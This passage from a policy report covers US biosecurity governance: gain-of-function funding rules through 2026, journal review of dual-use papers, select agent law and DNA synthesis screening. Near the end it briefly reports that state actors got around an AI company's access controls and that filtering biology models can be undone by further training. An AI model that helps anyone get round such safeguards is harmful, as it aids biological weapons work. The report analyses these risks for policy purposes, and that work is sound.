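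The NSABB proposed broader rules in 2023, and the White House issued a new policy in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy would subject more experiments to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have. Research on extinct pathogens would get the closest scrutiny. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch gave the policy an "A minus". He thought it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would get little detailed information about risky projects.

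The policy still did not cover privately funded research. COGR, an association of research institutions, noted that NIH encouraged institutions to apply the rules to research that had no federal funding but didn't require it. Scientists who broke the rules could lose access to federal grants, and The Dispatch, an American news site, reported that their institutions could lose funding too.

### The 2025 order

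The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, under a plan NIH (2025) published that January. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to replace the policy. The order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025). Officials published the new policy almost eleven months after that deadline.

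The pause was much less flexible than the one in 2014. In June 2025, NIH announced that it would terminate projects by foreign organisations in countries of concern, or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend all others that met the definition. It would not consider requests for exceptions, whereas exceptions to the 2014 pause had allowed the five MERS projects to restart early.

In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects. 虎嗅网 reports that about half concerned tuberculosis, although the disease spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Other suspended projects studied human antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list, because some of the bacteria and fungi on it posed little risk to the public.

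The list was so broad partly because NIH's leaders had overruled their own specialists. Staff at its infectious disease institute had identified projects that might qualify and then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. NIH called this inappropriate in a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, directed them to submit the full list. Memoli may have read the order correctly, since it covered research that could potentially be dangerous. But he set aside the judgement of the people best placed to tell a tuberculosis study from a pandemic risk.

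### What is in force in December 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal agencies from funding any dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy is dated 20 July 2026 and became public on 28 July. In a statement that day, the NIH director called the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)).

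The ban covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Most of the outcomes resemble the Fink committee's categories, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or helping it resist a vaccine. Two additions are making a population more susceptible to a pathogen and recreating an extinct one. Falling into one of these categories, which in 2003 was a reason for scientists to discuss an experiment, can now make the experiment ineligible for federal money.

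*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on possible consequences. Under this approach, the rules would have covered horsepox if an American scientist had proposed recreating it with federal money. The approach also makes it harder to tell which research the rules cover, because "societal consequences" include overwhelmed hospitals, trade losses and the spread of harmful information. According to a footnote, officials should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the harm, so whether the ban applies may depend on the balancing of risks and benefits that the ban was supposed to end.

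Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposed work meets the definition. If it might, they and an institutional committee analyse the risks, and a new independent body reviews the proposal, normally within 90 days. The agency can fund the project only after this body has checked that the work is not dangerous gain-of-function research. The risk management plan must ensure that no such research happens, whereas earlier plans could allow risky work with precautions. The new body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists reported no concern.

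Independent review removes one weakness of the old system, in which the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else should examine it. Audits give scientists a reason to answer carefully, but the heavy penalties, which include up to five years without federal life-science funding, may also make them avoid work they are unsure about. A scientist who gets an unexpected dangerous result, as the Australian mousepox researchers did, must stop work and report the result within 24 hours, and can lose funding for failing to recognise it.

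The ban does not cover privately funded research. An institution that receives federal life-science funding must identify and report privately funded research of the banned kind every year, but the policy only encourages it to prevent that research. The policy also encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, but does not require them to. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law.

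The ban also does not cover work done purely on a computer, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. A federally funded expert may use AI to design a new biological agent, and the rules apply once the expert proposes to make it. A group of officials will monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The exemption allows a great deal of harmless modelling, but it leaves all the protection to the later step of making the agent, which funding rules cover only when a scientist has federal money or works at a federally funded institution.

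The new policy has formally replaced those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, but the 2025 suspension still governs the affected projects. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the suspension will end once agencies have issued their guidance and set up the independent body. The body was due in October and the guidance in November, although another passage of the policy allows agencies until January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers, still told institutions to watch for agency guidance and described the flagged projects as paused. Institutions have until mid-January to set up their own committees, and until then the US system for deciding what the strict prohibition covers will be only partly in place.

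### Which work stopped, moved or resumed

The 2014 pause delayed more research than it ended. Ten of the 21 halted projects restarted under exemptions, and Fouchier and Kawaoka got permission to resume about four years after the pause began. The 40 projects from 2025 have been on hold for more than a year, and NIH has since suspended at least several more.

It is much harder to tell how much work moved elsewhere. Private money can at least make it unclear whether federal rules apply to a project. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined parts of two coronavirus strains without asking NIH first. In the dispute that followed, the university said it had paid for the experiments itself, although the scientists had acknowledged federal grants in their paper. The experiments hadn't necessarily been moved to university funding to avoid review.

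Virologists argue that these restrictions weaken defences against natural outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology said the 2026 policy would impede the country's response to infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. One of the society's officials would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than prohibit research on detection and treatment. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports a similar warning from infectious disease specialists.

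Some of the benefits they describe are better supported by evidence than others. After the H5N1 experiments, some experts hoped that health agencies could watch wild viruses for the same genetic changes. Others told the Congressional Research Service that surveillance was too limited, and that looking for known changes might cause people to miss different ones with the same effect. Kawaoka himself thought it more important to look for dangerous traits than for particular changes. It is therefore uncertain how much surveillance lost. The delays to MERS, tuberculosis and antibody research are clearer, and they affected work that few people considered a pandemic risk.

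Critics of gain-of-function research objected for years that the rules covered too little. The 2014 pause applied to only three kinds of virus, the review that followed examined three projects, and private laboratories could ignore both. The 2026 policy addresses the objection about pathogens but largely fails to address the one about private funding. Even Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy's effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told Science that the policy was meant to discourage all research related to infectious disease.

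Broadening a funding rule mainly adds burdens for people who apply for federal money and answer the questions honestly. Broadening it may still be worthwhile if the higher estimates of accident risk are even roughly right, since honest scientists have accidents too. But the rule does little to restrain experts who work for other governments. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of them involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. The company linked significant dual-use research to "state actors of concern" who routinely got around its access controls. It could not be sure what they intended, but an American grant condition would not have stopped them.

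## Journal review and the withholding of results

Funding rules apply only to researchers who want the funding, but a journal can refuse or ask for changes to any paper, no matter who paid for the research. In a typical security review, a referee, an editor or software flags a paper, and specialists advise on how someone might misuse it. The editor then publishes it, asks for changes or refuses it.

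Leading journals committed to such reviews in February 2003. The Journal Editors and Authors Group (2003), in *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*, agreed that some information is too dangerous to publish, but could not yet specify it "with lists or definitions". The group also agreed that a paper "should be modified, or not be published" if an editor decides that the potential harm of publishing it outweighs the benefit. The 32 signatories included the editors of Science, Nature and PNAS, as well as Eckard Wimmer and Ariella Rosengard, who had led the poliovirus and smallpox studies that the Fink committee examined.

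The same statement says that journals must publish enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. These two commitments conflict in the cases that matter most, because the details that would help an attacker are often the ones a reader needs to check the result.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which had pressed for the meetings, now has a fuller procedure than most publishers. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, describe how its 16 journals automatically search submissions for worrying words, including the names of select agents. People also assess each paper against a set of questions, and this may catch a dangerous experiment on an unlisted organism. The editor-in-chief reviews any flagged paper and can consult a committee that includes current and former members of the NSABB.

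Other journals rely more on authors. According to Science Editor, a magazine for journal editors, PNAS and Science ask scientists whether their own work might be dual-use research of concern, and the journals may also consult security experts. Asking scientists works only if they have thought about misuse. Harris (2016) told a National Academies committee that British researchers held seminars with about 3,000 life scientists between 2004 and 2008 and found that very few had thought about it.

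### How often journals changed or refused papers

Around 2010, few journals had a written policy on dual-use papers. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 randomly chosen life-science journals, of which 155 replied. About 12 of those 155 had such a policy, and about nine had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled papers of this kind without having heard the term "dual use".

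Harris cited a similar survey from 2011, which reached 127 editors. Only 11 said their journal had a written policy, and about nine in ten of the journals without a policy did not plan to write one. Yet nearly three-quarters of the editors agreed that they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity when reviewing papers.

Harris also listed the ten papers known to have gone to the NSABB, or to have been refused or cut by a journal, between the board's creation in 2004 and July 2016.

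| Papers | Who raised or assessed the concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two on the 1918 influenza virus, 2005 | NSABB | Published with an editorial |
| One on genetic variation in smallpox, 2005 | NSABB | Published; the board had asked for more context |
| One on an anthrax vaccine, 2011 | NSABB | Published; the board had mainly criticised the science |
| Two on H5N1 bird flu, 2011 to 2012 | NSABB | Published after revision |
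| Two on a new botulinum toxin, 2013 | Journal | Published without the genetic sequence |
| One on smallpox and diagnostic tests | Journal | Refused, then published elsewhere |
| One on modelling anthrax attacks | Journal | Refused |

Journal review therefore kept information out of print in at most three of the ten cases: the two botulinum papers and perhaps the anthrax model. The smallpox paper shows that one editor's refusal may achieve little when the author can submit the work elsewhere.

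According to Gordon and colleagues, ASM's journals have never refused a paper or removed details from one because of dual-use concerns, although they have published some with editorials. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Harris's account, because Harris did not name the journals that refused the smallpox and anthrax papers.

Counts like these probably miss some of review's effects. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that editors have several times persuaded authors to remove or change details, and such agreements may never become public. Some authors may also leave details out before they submit.

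Better figures would require more openness from the organisations involved. In *The Biorisk Management Casebook*, Greene, Brink and colleagues (2023) studied how funders, laboratories and publishers handle risky research, and found that organisations with established procedures rarely document them formally and are reluctant to share them, particularly in public. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* suggests that journals should publish reviewers' comments on dual-use risks alongside the paper, which would at least show how editors decided to accept the papers they published.

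### The 1918 influenza papers

The NSABB received its first manuscripts in September 2005, about two months after its first meeting. Scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. *Science* was preparing to publish a study of the reconstructed virus, and *Nature* was preparing to publish the last three of the virus's gene sequences.

As Shea recounts, the US health secretary asked the board for advice before the papers appeared. Its members all agreed that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse. They wanted the authors to say more about the public health benefits and recommended an editorial on the security questions. Both papers came out in October, and the decisions to do the work and to publish it raised some public concern.

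The board also advised the government to examine how laboratories should contain 1918 viruses. This advice was sensible but late, since the reconstructed virus already existed.

The board approved of publication, so the case did not show what would happen if the board objected. The health department had no authority over journals, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the department had once tried and failed to discourage a journal from publishing a worrying paper.

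### The H5N1 papers

The NSABB did object in late 2011, when it reviewed the two H5N1 ferret studies. Fouchier's Dutch team had submitted one to Science, and Kawaoka's American team had submitted the other to Nature. The board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to publish the conclusions without the methods and genetic data that would let someone repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board worried mainly about deliberate misuse and secondarily about accidents in other laboratories.

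The health department adopted this advice, and both journals voluntarily held the papers back. But the plan depended on giving the missing details to people with a good reason to see them, such as health officials watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and nobody had a system for doing that.

To create a system for sharing the full papers only with approved readers, somebody would have had to decide which details to restrict, store them securely, choose who could read them and penalise anyone who passed them on. These decisions would also have involved more than one country, because each team had submitted its paper to a journal in another country. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no authority was both able and willing to decide who should receive the full information. The US government began to explore such a system but concluded that it was not feasible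 for these two papers.

In February 2012, experts meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended full publication. They were concerned about a 2011 agreement under which countries share influenza virus samples and the benefits of research on them. The Congressional Research Service explains that some countries might see withholding results as a breach of that agreement and send fewer samples. Withholding the details could therefore have harmed the surveillance that the research was supposed to help.

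The NSABB considered revised manuscripts in March and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's with further changes. The board said it had relied on new information in the manuscripts, unpublished data about the disease and a classified security briefing. One dissenter wrote to NIH that problems with the process had led to flawed decisions.

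It is hard to tell how far the new evidence explains the reversal. The board also considered pandemic preparedness and international relations, but did not say how much weight it gave each factor. There was also no system for giving selected readers access to the details, so removing them would have withheld them from health agencies as well as possible attackers.

Nature's editors, who had commissioned their own risk assessment, said they would not consider removing key details from any future paper or limiting those details to selected readers. The editor of Science instead called for an international system to share sensitive details with people who needed them.

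### Export licences and the choice between publishing and classifying

The Dutch government went further than advice. Harris notes that it barred Fouchier from sending his paper to the American journal until he obtained an export licence. It granted the licence in April 2012, but his employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court over whether he had needed one. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013 and rejected the argument that the work was exempt as basic research. An appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, without settling whether the paper had needed a licence.

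American export law can discourage withholding. Results that scientists ordinarily publish and share count as "fundamental research" and need no licence. The Congressional Research Service says research can lose this exemption if the government insists on a security review before publication. Scientists might then need a licence to discuss the work with a foreign colleague in the same American laboratory, and could face fines or prison for discussing it without one. A university therefore has good reason to refuse a grant that requires such a review. Harris saw a benefit in licensing, which would provide a legal process for deciding who could receive the details a journal had left out.

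Under a 1985 directive, US policy also recognises only two options for federally funded basic research: scientists can publish it freely, or the government can classify it. Classification made little sense for the H5N1 studies, because the teams had done the work in unclassified laboratories. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* argues that this choice between two extremes helps explain why editors have almost always published such papers in full. According to the National Academies, the Fink committee had supported the directive and did not want an intermediate category of "sensitive but unclassified" research.

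The botulinum papers show that a journal can sometimes publish a finding without its dangerous details. The toxin appeared to resist the available antisera, so doctors needed to know that it existed, but few needed its genetic sequence. The researchers agreed to leave the sequence out. The danger was also likely to be temporary, because scientists could develop a new antiserum and then release the sequence. Withholding was harder for H5N1 because health agencies in many countries might have wanted the details and nobody could say when it would be safe to publish them.

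### What review can still control at this stage

By the time a paper reaches a journal, its authors have already done the experiment and can do it again. Their colleagues often know about it. Fouchier, for example, had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the NSABB gave its advice.

Scientists can also post a preprint, a version of a paper that appears online before peer review. In 2017 *Preprinting Microbiology* urged preprint servers to adopt the kind of dual-use screening that microbiology journals already had. If a server doesn't screen a paper well, anyone may be able to download it before a journal reviews it, however careful the journal is.

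A committee that reviews a proposal can avoid both the risk of doing the experiment and the risk of publishing it. An editor decides after the experiment has been done, when much of its benefit will be lost if nobody can read the results. This probably makes editors more likely to publish than a committee would be to approve the same work in advance. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists disputes over the 1918 virus, H5N1, a similar study of another bird flu virus, and horsepox, all of which ended in publication.

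Defenders of journal review reply that publication still affects how many other people can repeat the work. The Fink committee recommended review at this stage because publication spreads results more widely than anything else, including to people who would misuse them. In a hypothetical case, one team makes a dangerous discovery that 20 other teams could reproduce from a short summary and 500 could reproduce from full instructions. If the journal publishes only the summary, 21 teams can do the work instead of 501.

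Journal review therefore mainly controls how knowledge spreads from one group of experts to other experts and to partly trained people. It does nothing to stop the original team, and it may make little difference to novices, since most of them could not follow the full instructions. The Congressional Research Service thought that publication could let people repeat experiments they lacked the skill to devise, but that anyone trying to recreate the H5N1 viruses would still need more technical knowledge than the papers contained. Other experts can learn even from a summary that the goal is achievable.

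AI could weaken this control by helping readers fill in what a journal has left out. In the example, a model that did this well would let many of the 500 teams succeed with only the summary. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol could largely rebuild biological AI tools from the papers describing them, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. But those papers were uncensored and described software, so the test doesn't show that a model could reconstruct a laboratory method that an editor had removed.

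### Journals and biological data in 2025 and 2026

Journals were still handling these papers differently when WHO met publishers, editors and a preprint publisher on 30 September 2025. Editors in 2003 would have recognized some of the methods they discussed, such as author declarations and expert review. According to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, participants struggled with differing definitions of dual-use research, authors who knew little about it, and new technologies such as AI. The report calls for more consistent assessments and better management of sensitive data and code, and warns that authors can publish by other routes.

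Data need separate attention because a dataset can be harmless to read but useful for training an AI model. After a conference marking the 50th anniversary of Asilomar, more than 100 researchers called for measures, including controls on access to data, to prevent harmful uses of biological AI. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in Science in February 2026, builds on that call by proposing that governments, funders and other organisations restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. The main concern is new data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads.

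Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compared the proposal to the rules for sensitive health records, which approved researchers can use under conditions. Under the proposal, most biological data would stay open. Axios also noted that the White House was pushing for faster progress through the Genesis Mission, a programme that aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets.

There is some evidence that restricting data would limit what models can do. When developers left viral data out of the training of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, the models did substantially worse on tasks involving viruses. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this approach on protein models whose weights anyone can download. The institute found that filtering reduced the targeted ability while largely preserving others,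 but the protection did not necessarily last if someone trained the model further.

That weakness is an argument for restricting the data as well as filtering them. If the missing data are freely available, a skilled user can download them and put back what the developer took out. If only approved researchers can get them, the user has to find or produce a substitute. The proposal concentrates on new data because nobody can recall copies of datasets that are already public.

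Unlike the plan for the H5N1 papers, data controls let funders set the terms before an experiment begins, so they don't have to invent an access system while two journals wait to publish. Someone still has to decide which researchers qualify, including those in other countries, and decide quickly in an outbreak. Chinese scientists' rapid release of the coronavirus genome in January 2020 helped others start work on vaccines, and a slow approval process could have led to more deaths.

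Data restrictions would also affect experts unequally. They could stop a skilled programmer who has no laboratory from training a more dangerous model, but a team equipped to measure the same traits, such as one in a state weapons programme, could produce its own data.

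## Legal controls on dangerous materials and the people who handle them

Someone who knows how to do a dangerous experiment still needs the materials. Since 1997, US law has restricted who may handle the pathogens and toxins on its select agent list. These restrictions also cover privately funded laboratories, which the research policies do not. Companies that make DNA to order have added their own checks, which governments are only now starting to require.

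### How the select agent rules work

Two federal departments, Health and Human Services and Agriculture, maintain the list and must review it at least every two years. For human diseases, they consider how severe an illness is, how easily it spreads, and whether doctors can treat or prevent it. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, counted 65 agents and toxins on the list. The original list had 42 and left out those that affect only animals or plants. Morse knows the system well but isn't a neutral judge of it, because he worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules.

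A laboratory must register with the government before it can possess, use or transfer anything on the list, and must submit a security plan for approval. It then names the people who need access and submits their fingerprints, and the Justice Department checks whether the law bars any of them. The law bars people under indictment or convicted of a serious crime, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people with a dishonourable military discharge, and anyone who has ever been committed to a mental institution. It also bars people in the country illegally and most nationals of countries that the US government says support terrorism. Officials can also refuse anyone they reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

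Registered laboratories keep inventories, get approval for each transfer, and report any theft, loss or release. In 2009, the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* reported that the CDC inspected each laboratory it regulated at least once every three years and announced its visits in advance. A laboratory that breaks the rules can be fined or lose its registration. A person who possesses a biological agent without a peaceful reason can go to prison for up to ten years.

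### How the rules grew

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had some training in microbiology and ties to the Aryan Nations, bought plague bacteria from a culture collection by passing off his home as a laboratory. The collection's staff became suspicious when he called to complain about the delivery time, and police recovered the vials unopened. No law barred him from having plague bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud instead.

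Congress responded in 1996 with a law on transfers. From April 1997, anyone who sent or received a listed agent had to register, but a laboratory that only kept its old stocks did not. This gap mattered after the anthrax letters of 2001, when the FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the bacterium and got a list that was probably incomplete. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 introduced the bars on individuals and made unjustified possession a crime. A 2002 law required registration for possession as well and required the government to check each person who wanted access.

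The most recent major change followed the FBI's conclusion that the anthrax had come from an Army laboratory. In 2010 President Obama ordered stricter rules for the most dangerous agents, and officials put 13 of them in a new category called Tier 1. Laboratories that hold these agents must assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing them afterwards. They must also train staff every year to report suspicious behaviour, limit entry outside working hours, and install extra barriers and alarms. The new tier partly addressed the NSABB's 2009 objection that applying the same controls to every listed agent obstructed research on the less dangerous ones.

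### Enforcement and the Butler case

These rules can stop work, which institutional review of experiments has rarely done. In 2007 the CDC suspended Texas A&M University's registration, reportedly because the university had let people without clearance handle select agents and had been slow to disclose that workers had been exposed to them. By 2009 the government had fined 12 organisations a total of almost $1.9 million.

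Auditors nevertheless found that 11 of the 15 universities and all eight of the other laboratories they examined did not fully follow the rules. Many of these breaches may have been minor, but they are a reason not to assume that registered laboratories are secure.

The best-known prosecution was of Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University. In January 2003 he reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory, and dozens of federal agents arrived to look for them. Butler then signed a statement saying he had destroyed the vials by accident, but later said investigators had pressed him into signing it. Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences. A jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of smuggling plague samples into the country, but convicted him on 47 counts, three over a shipment of samples to Tanzania and 44 over drug-company money he had kept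 from his university. He was sentenced to two years in prison.

Nobody showed that Butler meant to harm anyone, and the investigation began because he reported a problem himself. His supporters, who included several Nobel laureates, feared the case would drive scientists away from this research. The case also gave laboratories a reason to hesitate before reporting a loss, although the system depends on such reports.

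Scientists support the rules more than the reaction to the case might suggest. In a survey that Morse cites, 93% of investigators said these agents should be regulated, and respondents considered the background check the most effective part of the system. But many worried that an accidental violation could damage their careers. About 200 organisations had given up or destroyed their stocks rather than register.

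### What the rules did to research

In 2010, Dias and colleagues tried to measure the rules' burden on research by counting papers on anthrax and Ebola virus per million dollars of funding, before and after 2002. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules do not cover. The last column of the table is calculated from the figures Morse reports.

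| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole increase. Relative to *Klebsiella* papers, anthrax papers became about 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers about 1.5 times as expensive.

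The boom in biodefence spending probably affected even the adjusted figures. According to Issues in Science and Technology, NIH's budget for this research rose from $25 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2002, and some of the money went on building secure laboratories. Such a sudden increase would lower the number of papers per dollar for some years even without new rules. Morse adds that the study did not account for the kind of research or the rising cost of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories.

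The total number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose markedly after 2002. New scientists entered the field, though many did not stay, and more institutions took part. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. Scientists whom Dias and colleagues interviewed said their partnerships had survived, but that paperwork and limits on sending samples had slowed them. The rules evidently made research slower and more expensive, though this study can't show by how much. It gives little support to the fear that the rules would drive most scientists out of the field.

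The benefits are even harder to measure. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses or releases and none of theft. The only confirmed loss was a shipment that the FBI concluded had been destroyed in transit. The rules may have deterred thieves, or hardly anyone may have tried to steal. Laboratories can also report only the thefts they notice, and an inventory is a weaker check on living organisms than on other materials because a small stolen sample can be grown into more.

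### What checks on people can detect

The select agent system gives only cleared people access to dangerous material. It therefore offers the least protection against a cleared insider who decides to misuse that access, as Bruce Ivins did if the FBI was right that he sent the anthrax letters.

A background check can find only what somebody has already recorded, such as a conviction or a link to a terrorist group. It therefore misses intentions that a person has never acted on, and it is little help in predicting whether a scientist with a clean record will become resentful or desperate ten years later. Continuing assessments of people with access to Tier 1 agents are meant to address this. They might pick up threats, drug or alcohol problems, or unexplained visits to the laboratory at night, provided that colleagues notice them and are willing to report them.

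A panel that later reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records concluded that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if officials had known about it. This suggests that better checks might have stopped him, but an assessor, unlike the panel, has to pick out one dangerous person among thousands of harmless ones without knowing whom to look for.

At the end of 2012, about 13,000 people had approval to handle select agents. Suppose one of them was dangerous, and a psychological assessment could identify nine in ten dangerous people while wrongly flagging one in 20 of the others. It would flag about 650 harmless people and still have a one in ten chance of missing the dangerous one. If everyone it flagged were excluded, many scientists would lose their work, and the rest might avoid psychiatric treatment as a result. Assessments are more useful for deciding who needs support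 or closer supervision than for predicting who will attack.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies can make DNA to a customer's specification, so laboratories no longer have to get all their genetic material from existing organisms. The select agent rules cover part of this trade. Berman (2026) explains in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* that the rules apply to DNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and that both the supplier and the customer must be registered to have it. Screening orders helps suppliers follow these rules and can also identify other orders that deserve a closer look.

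A supplier that screens orders compares the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also confirms who the customer is and, if the sequence raises a concern, asks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which companies and other private groups developed screening software for voluntary use.

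An order from an established institution usually passes screening more easily, because the supplier can confirm that the institution exists, that the buyer works there and that it does this kind of research. The supplier can confirm little about a buyer with no affiliation. Sorting customers this way is reasonable, since most people who order from universities are honest. But Berman notes that a malicious person may work inside a legitimate institution, which makes detection difficult. If an expert's ordinary research requires a worrying sequence, both the order and the customer will look legitimate, and the supplier cannot know what the expert will do with the sequence.

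The rules on screening differ between the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

| Place | Main instrument | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of 5 November 2026 | Binding on recipients of federal life-science funding, in stages until October 2027; voluntary for others |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Not yet law |

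The American policy requires recipients of federal life-science research funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from approved suppliers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New DNA-making machines must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

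The policy replaces a 2024 framework. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance under that framework. Independent testing should make their assurances more reliable, although Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* news story.

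The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and neither do the federal rules on risky research. The gap may be smaller for DNA screening, since federally funded organisations make up about three-quarters of the American customers for synthetic DNA, according to an estimate Berman cites. A supplier that has to screen orders from most of its customers may find it simpler to screen them all, but it is not required to. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A bill from senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* supports the bill.

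The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the country, but it is voluntary. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law to make screening compulsory. In the EU, the proposed Biotech Act would introduce screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The proposal describes national rules as "divergent or absent". The Act was still a proposal in April, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and in June the European Parliament had not yet settled its position on a companion directive.

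American rules may have some effect abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that this could spread screening through economic incentives rather than diplomacy. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, point out that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no legal duty to screen.

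### Why these controls stop novices more often than experts

A novice with no connection to a laboratory can't register to hold select agents and would struggle to satisfy a careful DNA supplier. An expert may already have a registered laboratory, a clean record and a good reason for an order. Experts also depend less on suppliers. Most select agents occur in nature, and Morse accepts that the rules may be of limited benefit against people with enough microbiological training to do without a culture collection. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins similarly objects that the American screening policy concentrates on synthetic DNA when scientists have other ways to modify organisms.

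This difference can change how the two groups compare. In the earlier example, 11 technically educated novices and two experts intended to attack, a ratio of 5.5 to one. Righetti's figures for the share who would get past practical obstacles (26% of STEM graduates and 65% of biology PhDs) reduce the ratio to 2.2 to one. If controls instead stopped 90% of the novices and only 30% of the experts, 1.1 novices and 1.4 experts would remain, so experts would outnumber novices even before counting their greater chance of success. Nobody has measured these shares, but any estimate of novice uplift that ignores material controls will probably overstate the risk from novices relative to experts.

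However, the controls depend on people's standing with institutions, not their skill. A new student in an approved laboratory may have easier access to materials than an expert virologist who has lost a job. For this reason, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes that suppliers will respond to the American policy by screening all their customers, which would hinder skilled people acting alone. AI companies that vet users before loosening restrictions face the same difficulty, since they can check a person's employer more easily than their intentions.

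These controls rely largely on lists, so they also work better against known threats than new ones. Berman reports that AI can now help design harmful sequences that no list includes, so researchers are trying to develop screening based on what a sequence does. Until that works reliably, DNA screening will do more to stop people from reproducing a known pathogen, which is the main concern about novices, than to stop an expert from making something new.

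These laws do little to restrain state programmes, because a government can license its own laboratories and clear its own staff. Many countries have no comparable law. According to an index Berman cites, more than 100 of 195 countries had no biosecurity framework in 2021.

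## Controls on what experts can do with AI models

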